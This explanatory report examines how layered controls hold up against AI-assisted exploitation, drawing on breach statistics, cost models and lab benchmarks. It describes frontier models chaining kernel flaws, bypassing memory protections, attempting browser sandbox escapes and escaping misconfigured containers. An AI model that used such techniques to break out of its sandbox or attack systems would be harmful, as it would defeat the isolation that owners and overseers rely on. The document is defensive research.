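# Layered security controls against AI-accelerated exploitation: what each one buys and where it fails

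## What the controls are and what AI changes for attackers

Attackers break into computer systems by using machines or accounts without permission, usually to steal data, extort money or spy. Defenders can remove the flaws that attackers use, mostly by installing the software maker's fixes, called patches. They can also arrange systems so that an intruder finds few ways in, can reach little once inside, or sets off an alarm. Sandboxing, zero trust, canary tokens, a smaller attack surface and application allowlisting are controls of this second kind. Defence in depth means placing several of these controls in an attacker's path, so that the failure of one is not enough for the attack to succeed.

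These controls matter more now because most organisations need weeks to patch, while AI models can find flaws and help write working attacks much faster than that.

### One intrusion, step by step

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes a series of intrusions by an espionage group with links to China, which Mandiant labels UNC5221. The group started at a VPN appliance, a device that must face the internet because remote staff use it to reach the company network. The appliance had a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. UNC5221 had an exploit for it, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that no fix existed when the group used it. UNC5221 used two zero-days in the same VPN product within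 three months.

One exploit was enough to take over the appliance. When no single exploit gets past every protection, attackers use several in sequence, called an exploit chain. In the ToolShell attacks of July 2025, for instance, attackers could combine two flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server.

UNC5221 then put its own malware on the appliance. One piece ran only in memory and hooked into the web process. Another sat inside the function that reads encrypted traffic and did nothing until incoming data began with a set marker, then decrypted and ran whatever followed. Next the group took passwords from the appliance's configuration files and logged in to the VPN as if it were staff. From there it moved to other machines, a stage called lateral movement. It targeted backup and management systems, and searched administrators' command histories and internal documents for plaintext passwords.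 In one case it exported a backup of the system that held the victim's most powerful credentials, uploaded it to a cloud storage service and extracted the credentials outside the victim's network.

UNC5221 is more skilled than most intruders, but its route is common. A ransomware group that Mandiant labels UNC6361 also entered through devices at the network's edge, using publicly known flaws, and moved from there to other systems. It then encrypted files for ransom.

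The five controls act at different points on that route:

- The attack surface is all the services, features and accounts that an attacker can reach and try. Reducing it acts before first access, because nobody can exploit a login page from the internet if the internet cannot reach it.
- A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, even after an attacker controls it. It acts just after an exploit works: a tightly sandboxed web process on the VPN appliance would not have had the configuration files within reach.
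- Application allowlisting lets only approved programs run and blocks everything else, so it acts when intruders start their own tools. It helps less against code that runs inside an approved process, as UNC5221's did.
- Zero trust means checking every request by identity, device and context, and granting no access merely for being inside the network. It acts from the first stolen login onwards, often together with network segmentation, which divides a network so that a machine in one part cannot freely reach machines in another.
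- A canary token is a planted file, credential or link that no legitimate user needs, so that any use of it raises an alarm. It acts while the intruder is searching, and someone combing internal documents for passwords is exactly the person likely to try a false one.

Such alarms could help because victims often learn of intrusions late or from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and 122 days in espionage cases.

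An exploit mitigation is a protection built into a program or operating system that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit but doesn't remove it. A friction control makes an attack slow or tedious, but not impossible. A hard barrier is a control that an attacker can't get past by effort alone, without another flaw or a secret. Whether a control is friction or a hard barrier can depend on how it is set up. For example, network segmentation is close to a hard barrier when there is no route between two parts of the network, but mostly friction when there is a badly guarded one.

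### How intruders get in

The other large yearly source is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecommunications company. It pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant counts only its own investigations, but the two sources agree closely on the share of intrusions that begin with an exploited vulnerability.

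| First access | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email) | 16% | 6% |
| Live deception (Verizon: pretexting; Mandiant: voice phishing) | 6% | 11% |
| Foothold left by an earlier intruder | no separate figure | 10% |

Exploitation has replaced credential abuse as the most common way in that Verizon recorded. Exploitation rose from 20% the year before, while credential abuse fell from 22%. Some of that fall comes from a change in categories. Verizon began to count pretexting, in which a caller or correspondent persuades the victim to do something, as a separate way in, and this category now includes cases that previously counted as credential abuse. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16%. Verizon also widened its pool of contributors and collected more data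 in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Such campaigns often exploit one flaw in one widely used product, so the bulk data may have raised the exploitation share somewhat.

Stolen passwords also remain a major problem. Credential abuse appears at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data, more than any other method in that comparison. Exploitation appears at some point in 32%, barely above its share of first access. The bases of these figures differ slightly, but they suggest that attackers use exploits mostly to get in and rely on credentials for much of what they do afterwards, as in the UNC5221 case. A control that deals only with exploits therefore leaves this later credential abuse unaddressed.

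The mix also depends on the target. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud compromises, attackers got in through exploits in only 6% of cases, while voice phishing was the most common route at 23%. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, exploits accounted for 51% of all cases.

### How fast exploitation follows, and how slowly patches do

Google's threat analysts track the mean time to exploit, the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. Mandiant's figures are 63 days for 2018, minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days for 2025. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation came before the patch.

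An average like this can mislead because a few flaws exploited long before they were patched can pull it below zero, even when many others were exploited only afterwards. Attackers also continue to exploit flaws after a patch is released. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before it was patched in April 2025, and Mandiant counts six more that began exploiting it afterwards. Flaws that have a patch victims have not yet installed are called n-days.

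Organisations are slow to install those patches. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon checked how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the catalogued vulnerabilities on their systems. The organisations had fully fixed 26% of these vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and had not started fixing 16%. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

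Defenders lost ground even though they appear to have worked harder. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to fix, up from 11 the year before, and defenders fixed 30% more instances before the flaws were listed in the catalogue than in 2024. In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of instances remained open a week after detection, regardless of the volume or the organisation's maturity. Verizon suggests that this may be something like a speed limit for patching as organisations now practise it. If that is right, there will always be a period of weeks in which organisations have to rely on other controls. For a zero-day, there is not yet a patch to install.

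### What AI speeds up

AI can shorten four parts of an attacker's work. The most basic is finding flaws. A model can read source code in bulk and test its guesses, and general-purpose models turn out to be good at this without special training for it, as deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, points out. (Francis deSouza is chief operating officer of Google Cloud.)

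A model can also turn a published patch into an exploit. Attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to find the flaw, then target anyone who has not installed the patch. The comparison takes skill and patience, so organisations that were slow to install patches used to be fairly safe for the first few weeks if they had no determined enemies.

The third part is exploit chains. Attackers can combine flaws that look harmless alone to gain full control, but doing so is fiddly. deSouza expects the practical difference between a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely and a modest one that works only on the local machine to shrink rapidly as AI agents learn to combine them. That would undermine the usual practice of patching severe flaws first and leaving the rest.

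The last capability is running many intrusions at once. Human attackers can build and maintain only so many exploits, and defenders have implicitly relied on that limit. In Verizon's modelling of about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years, the chance that attackers return to a flaw falls by roughly half after 30 days without activity, again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. An organisation can use that pattern to decide what to patch first. Verizon warns that the pattern depends on limited attacker capacity and that AI tools could undo it.

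Attackers are using AI tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 malicious actors it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 distinct attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Of the techniques for gaining initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities.

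Most of this activity used well-known techniques. The median technique already had 55 known malicious or offensive programs that carry it out, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one such program or none. Anthropic rated less than 1% of the actors as high or critical risk. The sample is limited to people Anthropic caught using its own models, and because Anthropic sorted their activity into an existing catalogue of techniques, a wholly new technique could not have shown up.

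### What was happening anyway

The figures above are mostly not the effect of AI. The mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had happened by 2024. Exploits have been the most common way in for six years running in Mandiant's data, a trend that began well before language models could write a usable exploit. Verizon found that 80% of the catalogued flaws that attackers exploit almost daily dated from before 2024, so organisations had ample time to fix them.

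Other accelerations have human causes. The median time between one group's break-in and its hand-over of access to a second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Mandiant attributes the drop to closer cooperation between criminals, in which the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original infection instead of selling the access later on a market.

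Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon's phishing data support this, since attackers used AI most heavily in phishing, yet the share of breaches that began with phishing hardly changed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a trade-press account, cites Verizon as saying that AI is cutting exploitation times from months to hours in some cases. That is quite believable for individual cases, but it doesn't explain the average, which had already dropped below zero before 2025 began.

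However, none of these numbers runs past February 2026, and the models that alarmed the industry came out that spring. The breach records therefore give a baseline but don't measure those models' effect. deSouza's forecast seems the most sensible: the gap between disclosure and exploitation had already largely closed, and the new problem is how many exploits an organisation will face at once. Defenders are already under some of that pressure from the volume of reported flaws. According to *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security standards, the backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including that of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

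### What the 2026 advice names

Much of the advice since April 2026 responds to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong results at writing exploits. In a roadmap dated 16 April, deSouza advises organisations to design networks on zero trust principles, expose less to the internet, and segment their networks, so that they can more easily contain an intruder who takes over an edge device with a zero-day. deSouza also recommends blocking unneeded outgoing connections from network devices and giving staff advance approval to disconnect or isolate a system while they test its permanent fix. The roadmap omits sandboxing, canary tokens and allowlisting. Google sells many of the products recommended in the post, so the selection is not a neutral ranking.

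Verizon advises readers to expect many patches from AI-assisted discovery, and to list and minimise what they expose to the internet. It suggests segmentation for old cellular routers that are hard to replace. From June to October 2025, it found between 45,000 and 50,000 obsolete modems with a publicly reachable management page.

Allowlisting mostly appears under other names. Mandiant recommends that organisations define a set of approved tools so that anything else stands out. This detects unapproved tools, whereas strict allowlisting would block them. Its full report goes further for machines that host virtual servers, recommending a setting that lets them run only installed software. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends two of CIS's standard controls against exploitation: the inventory and control of software, and continuous vulnerability management.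 CISA's catalogue covers only which flaws to fix first, leaving organisations to choose the other layers.

All of the advice includes reducing the attack surface, and Google's two sets of recommendations add zero trust and segmentation. Little of the advice is backed by measurements of how much any control helps.

### Where such measurements could come from

Theory can show when an extra layer multiplies an attacker's effort and when it only adds to it, but the numbers have to come from elsewhere. Some come from laboratory tests, in which a tester sets an AI model against a known flaw behind a known protection. The reason for success or failure is then fairly clear, but the tester has chosen the target and usually nobody is defending it. In a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences, a whole intrusion can run from first access to theft and live defenders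 can take part, though real networks are larger and messier.

Experiments with decoys can measure how much time attackers waste and how often they reveal themselves. The weakness of these experiments is that the attackers may be volunteers with nothing at stake.

Evidence from real incidents has the opposite strengths. An analyst can use a detailed reconstruction to find the step at which allowlisting would have stopped the intruder, but has to guess what the intruder would have tried next. Insurance and breach records cover thousands of organisations and actual losses, but it is hard to isolate the effect of one control from them, because a firm that keeps its attack surface small probably does other things well too. Surveys and audits measure how far organisations have adopted zero trust, but provide much less evidence of whether it stopped anyone. Reports of intrusions carried out with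 AI are the most direct evidence of the threat, but they cover only attacks that someone detected and chose to publish, and the publisher often also sells the model or the defence.

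## Theory: how layers raise an attacker's costs

In theory, each layer multiplies an attacker's costs. Suppose an attacker has to get past three controls, each control lets through one attempt in ten, and getting past one makes the others no easier. One attempt in a thousand then gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. At $50 an attempt, that comes to $50,000. Each further layer of the same quality multiplies the attacker's cost by ten, while the defender pays for only one more layer.

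AI lowers the price of a try. If a try costs $5, passing the same three layers costs only $5,000. Prices of this order are realistic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed, so an attacker has to pay for the failures as well.

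### When costs multiply and when they add

The multiplication holds only if an attacker who fails at any layer has to start again from the beginning. If the attacker can keep the access already gained, the tries add up instead of multiplying, so three layers that take about ten tries each take about 30 in total.

It also assumes that the layers share no weakness. Suppose instead that whatever gets the attacker past the first layer also gives them a 50% chance of getting past each of the other two. One try in 40 then succeeds (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), so at $5 a try, a success costs $200 on average.

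| Three layers | Average tries | Cost at $50 a try | Cost at $5 a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, attacker starts again after each failure | 1,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Shared weakness, attacker starts again after each failure | 40 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Independent, attacker keeps progress | 30 | $1,500 | $150 |
| Shared weakness, attacker keeps progress | 14 | $700 | $70 |

In this example, a tenfold fall in price hurts the defender less than either a shared weakness or an attacker who can keep their progress. An exploit that works on one machine tends to work on every machine with the same software, so an attacker may be able to spread the cost over many victims.

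Whether these costs deter an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives a break-even rule: attacks stop paying once the chance of blocking one exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of an attempt and b is the gain from a success. Suppose a success is worth $10,000 and three independent layers each block 90% of attempts. One attempt in a thousand succeeds, so an attempt is worth $10 on average. The attacker loses money if an attempt costs $50 and profits if it costs $5. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would cut the value of an attempt to $1, making even the $5 attempt unprofitable. With the shared weakness, an attempt is worth $250, and if each new layer blocks only half of the attempts that reach it, the defender needs six more layers to bring that below $5.

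This rule treats the attacker's methods as fixed. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), which models attacks on mobile networks, lets attackers spend resources to discover a new way around the defences. Stronger defences drive out ordinary attackers but give the most capable ones more to gain from a new route, and AI may reduce the resources needed to find one. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) has a similar result: attackers gain more from investing in AI when there is more defence for it to erode. I don't think these results show that defence is self-defeating.

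In the mobile-network model, the capable attacker is no better off than before, because the old routes yield less and the new one yields the same.

### Why layers fail together

Littlewood and Strigini, two reliability engineers, worked out how far the mathematics of backup systems carries over to security. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give this formula for two detectors, A and B, that face an unknown attack:

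P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates. The covariance measures how much the attacks that are hard for A to detect also tend to be hard for B. Independence means a covariance of zero, and the paper calls claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct".

Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks. Ordinary attacks make up 80% of the total, and each detector misses 2.5% of those. The other 20% are difficult, and each detector misses 40% of those. Then 3.25% of all attacks get past both detectors, whereas multiplying the two 10% miss rates predicts 1%. The rate is higher because some attacks are hard for both detectors, even though neither detector affects the other. An attacker who can choose to use only difficult attacks gets past both 16% of the time.

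The covariance can also be negative, and a defender should want it to be. If A misses a fifth of email attacks and no network attacks, and B does the reverse, each misses 10% of an even mix, but no attack gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, where each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. The two best products on the market may therefore make a worse pair than one good product and a mediocre one that misses different attacks.

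Layers add little protection if they share a weakness. For example, the internet's root name servers are 13 sets of machines that help computers find websites. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each set needs 13 times the effort of guessing one. The effort adds up rather than multiplies because the attacker keeps each password once it is found. If all 13 sets run software with the same back door, breaking into all of them takes little more effort than breaking into one.

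In an ordinary company, the shared weakness is often something that all the layers rest on:

- Containers, a common kind of sandbox, usually share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, files and devices. One kernel flaw can let an intruder out of every container on the machine.
- An identity provider handles logins for many applications at once. Zero trust checks at each application add little if an intruder can make the identity provider vouch for a false user.
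- An administrator may be able to change firewall rules, approve programs and silence alarms. Whoever steals that one account meets three layers as one.

Vendors can overlook dependencies between layers. Red Hat, which sells an enterprise version of Linux, recommends a hardened operating system, policy checks on administrative changes, and automated responses to alarms, and presents each as working independently. But the policy checks and the responses both run on its Ansible platform, which the company calls the single point of control. Red Hat's sample policy also exempts superuser accounts from the check on who may install patches.

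Antivirus products show how large the overlap can be. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) scanned 1,599 malicious programs, collected by decoy servers in 2008, with 32 antivirus engines every day for up to 30 days. After they excluded the six worst engines, none of the remaining 26 caught every program alone, but about a quarter of all pairs and just over half of all groups of three did between them.

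The engines' failures were still far from independent. At least once, 14 of the 26 engines missed the same program on the same day, though each engine missed less than 10% of the programs it scanned. If each had missed 10% independently, the chance of 14 or more missing a given program would be about 1 in 30 million, and the experiment offered only about 48,000 chances for it to happen. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a longer study of the same data, found that adding a second engine cut misses roughly tenfold on average. If failures had been independent, a second engine would have cut misses more than twentyfold, judging by the engines' individual scores.

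Adding a second engine clearly helped, but less than multiplying the engines' failure rates would predict. The data are old and cover only the part of each product that matches files against known malware, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products. The engines also did similar jobs. A sandbox and a canary token should be less likely to fail together than two antivirus engines, unless they depend on the same administrator.

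### Alarms and private rehearsal

Being able to make many attempts with little effort helps an attacker less if each attempt may expose the attack. Suppose each step of an intrusion has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acts on. An intrusion of ten steps then avoids such an alarm about 60% of the time, and one of 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). A layer that only adds steps can therefore be useful, even if every step is easy.

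Alarms also limit how often an attacker can try again. Suppose each failed try against the three layers from before has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. The attacker gets through before the alarm about 2% of the time if the layers are independent, and about 34% if they have the shared weakness. These odds don't depend on what a try costs, so AI changes them only if it makes attackers less likely to set off an alarm or better at getting through each layer. Cheap tries do, however, let an attacker who fails at one organisation move on to the next.

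The calculation assumes that someone responds quickly. In Mandiant's cases, the median time before anyone noticed the intruders was 14 days, so many organisations are far from meeting that assumption. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) suggests that faster response is a good use of money. When attacks are very cheap in this model, the best plan puts all the extra spending into it. Compared with a defender who could spend only on discovery, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Faster repair also makes attacks less rewarding, so attackers invest less in them.

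These protections don't work for a layer that attackers can practise on in private. Anyone can download a copy of an open-source operating system, and Carlini and colleagues worked this way, running each copy in a container with no internet connection. Failed attempts on a private copy set off no alarms at the target. The attacker also keeps all progress between attempts, so the effort needed to break through several layers of copied software tends to be the sum of the effort for each layer, rather than the product the defender hoped for.

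*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) describes a slow attack on an industrial motor controller. An attacker briefly taps the cable, records some encrypted messages and leaves. Because the encryption keys never change, the attacker can spend five or ten years trying to recover them elsewhere, perhaps with a purchased copy of the controller to study. Using different keys on the controller's three channels can substantially increase the effort required, but it does not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption.

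Secrets and alarms are different because an attacker encounters them only on the live target. A copy of the software does not contain the victim's passwords or show which of the victim's files are canary tokens. But secrets can leak. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a file-sharing service in FreeBSD, another operating system, that required two facts about the target machine. Guessing them could have meant trying about 4.3 billion values. The model found that if the server also ran a newer version of the service, that version would give almost all of the information to anyone who asked, leaving only a few guesses.

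### Friction controls and hard barriers

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic argued that friction controls may become considerably weaker against AI-assisted attackers, because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They wrote that hard barriers remain important.

One of their examples of a hard barrier is kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR), which puts the kernel's code and data at unpredictable places in memory. An attacker who can overwrite memory then doesn't know which addresses to overwrite. Another is W^X, a rule that no area of memory may be both writable and executable, so an attacker can't simply write new code there and run it.

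Their own cases support the distinction only in part. Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel but could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. The researchers credit the kernel's defence in depth. Starting from an ordinary account on the machine, however, the model built nearly a dozen working exploits by chaining two to four flaws, for example using one to learn where the kernel was in memory and another to overwrite it. On FreeBSD, it got control by rearranging code that was already in memory, a standard way around W^X. That kernel did not randomise its address, and the compiler had left out the usual overflow check for the affected buffer.

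KASLR worked in the sense that a single overwriting flaw was not enough, however persistent the attacker. But a persistent attacker can find a second flaw. A hard barrier like this adds roughly the effort of finding one more usable flaw, and AI is reducing that effort too. The FreeBSD case also shows that a barrier protects only the machines and code paths where it is present.

A control that adds friction can be elaborate and still take little time or money to overcome. One Linux protection stopped the model from reading most of the memory it needed, but the model identified the kinds of memory the protection exempted and used those instead. The complete exploit took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

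A long random key is a better barrier than KASLR because an attacker can't bypass it by finding one more flaw in an unrelated part of the kernel. The code that checks the key must still be correct, and Carlini and colleagues report flaws in widely used cryptography libraries that let an attacker, for example, forge certificates.

### The case for fixing the code instead

If attackers get past hard barriers by finding more flaws, the money may be better spent on removing flaws. An attacker facing three layers with ten usable flaws each has 1,000 possible chains, and removing nine flaws from each layer leaves one. The benefit of fixing code therefore also multiplies across layers, and attackers can't exploit a removed flaw however cheap AI becomes.

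The best evidence for this approach comes from Google's Android, where developers now write much of the new code in Rust. Rust is a memory-safe language, which means it prevents most of the errors that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that such errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, against a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in C and C++. A rate based on one case is uncertain, and people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if ten turned up in the Rust code, the rate would still be about 500 times lower.

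Google's developers also spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes and had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep contrasts Rust with the older layered protections, which were essential but slowed down both software and developers and still gave too little assurance.

Defenders hope AI will find the flaws in existing code before attackers do. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Browser makers had long accepted that they couldn't eliminate exploits, so they tried to make them too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Mozilla now thinks it can do better, because "the defects are finite" and AI makes them cheap to find. An attacker who spends months looking for a flaw has less of an advantage if the defender can find it in an afternoon.

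Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. That is hard to do, since the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Carlini and colleagues also want faster patching, because Mythos Preview could turn a published fix into a working exploit in less than a day.

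Mozilla says that it can't afford to stop and rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw. Mythos Preview found login systems that let people in without a password, an error that a programmer can make in any language. It also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor (the program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart) written in a memory-safe language, because code that interacts with hardware has to bypass some of the language's checks. The model did not build a working exploit for that flaw.

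Most organisations also didn't write the software they run. SC Media's *Operating at the speed of the adversary*, an opinion piece by the security executive Darren Death, argues that organisations can't re-engineer decades of old systems overnight, but can start exposing less to the internet and limiting lateral movement now. Even flawless code would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

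Layers also catch flaws that fixing misses, even at organisations that argue for fixing. Android's one near-miss in Rust would have been impossible to exploit on devices with Android's default memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages. The guard pages also turned a silent error into a crash, which helped Google find it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes many attempts by AI models to escape the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit. The attempts failed because Mozilla had earlier frozen those templates by default instead of fixing each escape separately. This example supports both fixing and layering, since the change removed a whole class of flaws and also strengthened a layer.

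Specifying who is spending the money resolves much of the disagreement. A software maker can remove a flaw for every customer at once, and the Android figures strongly support spending on that first. A hospital that buys its software can patch promptly, but otherwise it mainly chooses between layers.

### What layers cost the defender

Littlewood and Strigini point out that each additional detector brings false alarms, running costs and slower systems. False alarms are probably the most serious of these. If ten detectors each raise five false alarms a day, checking all 50 at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours of staff time. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a team with limited time and concludes that having people review every alert the AI flags is not the best way to catch attacks.

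A defender can cut false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree, but this gives up much of the benefit of having several. In the antivirus data, 1,353 of the 2,600 possible groups of three engines caught everything when one alarm was enough. When two of the three had to agree, only 119 did. Bishop and colleagues had no harmless files in their data, so they couldn't measure how many false alarms the stricter rule would have prevented.

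A new layer can also give attackers something new to attack. Gashi and colleagues' motor controller uses three channels so it can survive the failure of one, but an attacker who only wants to read the data needs to break into one of the three. Security products can also have flaws, and UNC5221 got in through the VPN appliance that was there to control access to the network.

A defender choosing one more layer should therefore compare products by the share of attacks each would stop among those that get past the existing layers. A product that stops 90% of all attacks, but only half of those that get past the other layers, cuts successful intrusions by 50%. One that stops 70% of all attacks, including 70% of those that get past the other layers, cuts them by 70%.

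## Laboratory tests: sandboxes against AI-written exploits

A tester can measure what share of attacks a protection stops by giving an AI model the same flaws twice, first with the protection off and then with it on. In May 2026, researchers published such a test on real flaws. Standard protections stopped most of the exploits the models wrote, but a smaller share of those written by the best model. Models released since then have done much better on similar tests and have broken into a few complete browsers and operating systems.

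### Mitigations inside a program

Most of the flaws in these tests are memory errors. For example, a program might reserve room for 100 bytes of input and then copy in 300. The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses them well may be able to take control of the program.

Stack canaries, which are unrelated to canary tokens, protect a function's return address. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards in an area of memory called the stack. An attacker who overwrites that address decides what the program runs next. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can place a secret random value, the canary, in front of the return address and add a check of that value before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the return address usually changes the canary too, and the program stops before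 the attacker gains control.

A canary doesn't help against errors elsewhere in memory or in functions where the compiler left it out. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit used an overflow in a function without a canary. Carlini and colleagues explain that FreeBSD's compiler setting adds canaries only to functions that contain character arrays, and the overflowed array held integers.

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places an ordinary program's memory regions at random addresses, as KASLR does for the kernel. It moves each region as a block, so one leaked address can reveal where everything else in that region is, and many programs have flaws that leak addresses.

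The V8 heap sandbox is a more specialised control within V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. Attackers target V8 because any web page can give it code to run. Without the sandbox, an attacker who corrupts one JavaScript object may be able to point it at any address in the program's memory. The sandbox limits this by making objects refer to things outside V8's memory by an entry number in a table. An attacker can still change the entry number but can't supply an arbitrary address, so they normally need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

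### Sandboxes around a program

The V8 heap sandbox works inside a single program, but most sandboxes enclose the whole program. The main types differ in what they share with the host, the machine they run on. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, send data and so on, and every system call that a sandboxed program is still allowed to make exposes kernel code that an intruder can attack.

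| Type | What it shares with the host | What an intruder needs to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered process | The kernel, through a short list of permitted system calls | A flaw in a permitted call, or in a more powerful program that handles its requests |
| Container | The kernel, usually through most everyday system calls | A kernel flaw, or a mistake in the container's setup |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, through the few calls that a stand-in kernel makes | A flaw in the stand-in, and usually another in the host |
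| Virtual machine | The processor and the virtual machine monitor | A flaw in the monitor or in the devices it imitates |

Browsers display web pages in filtered processes. These processes can't open the user's files directly and have to request access from the browser's main process, which can deny it. Containers start quickly and give each program its own view of files, other programs and the network.

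A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the real kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel is still inside the sandbox. Amazon's Firecracker runs stripped-down virtual machines, called microVMs, with very few emulated devices, which leaves less code to attack.

The stronger types are slower or harder to fit around existing software, and not everyone uses them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large AI providers typically run untrusted code in microVMs or behind user-space kernels, while many open-source AI agents and developers' tools use ordinary containers. In the same team's benchmark, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, leading models reliably escaped containers with common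 setup mistakes. Mythos Preview has since saturated the benchmark.

Sandboxes can also be nested. An attack that starts from a web page may have to escape the V8 heap sandbox, then escape the filtered process, and then get past the kernel's protections.

### The same flaws with defences off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities that the software makers had already patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, an AI model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code to read a secret string. An AI judge checks that the exploit used the given flaw and not an easier one nearby.

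Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with the defences under test off. They then turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Ordinary programs got stack canaries and ASLR, V8 got ASLR and the heap sandbox, and the kernel got KASLR and a restriction on user namespaces. User namespaces are a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as an administrator within its own isolated view of the machine. They also give the program access to more kernel code, so restricting them reduces the attack surface.

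| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The defences stopped most exploits in nearly every category, but their effectiveness depends heavily on the attacker. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the defences off, and 15 times as many with them on. A defender who tests a mitigation against today's average model will therefore overestimate how well it works against the best model, and probably against next year's average model.

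The models differed most clearly in V8, where Mythos Preview kept nearly half of its exploits and GPT-5.5 kept one in nine. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview both before and after, although the numbers are small.

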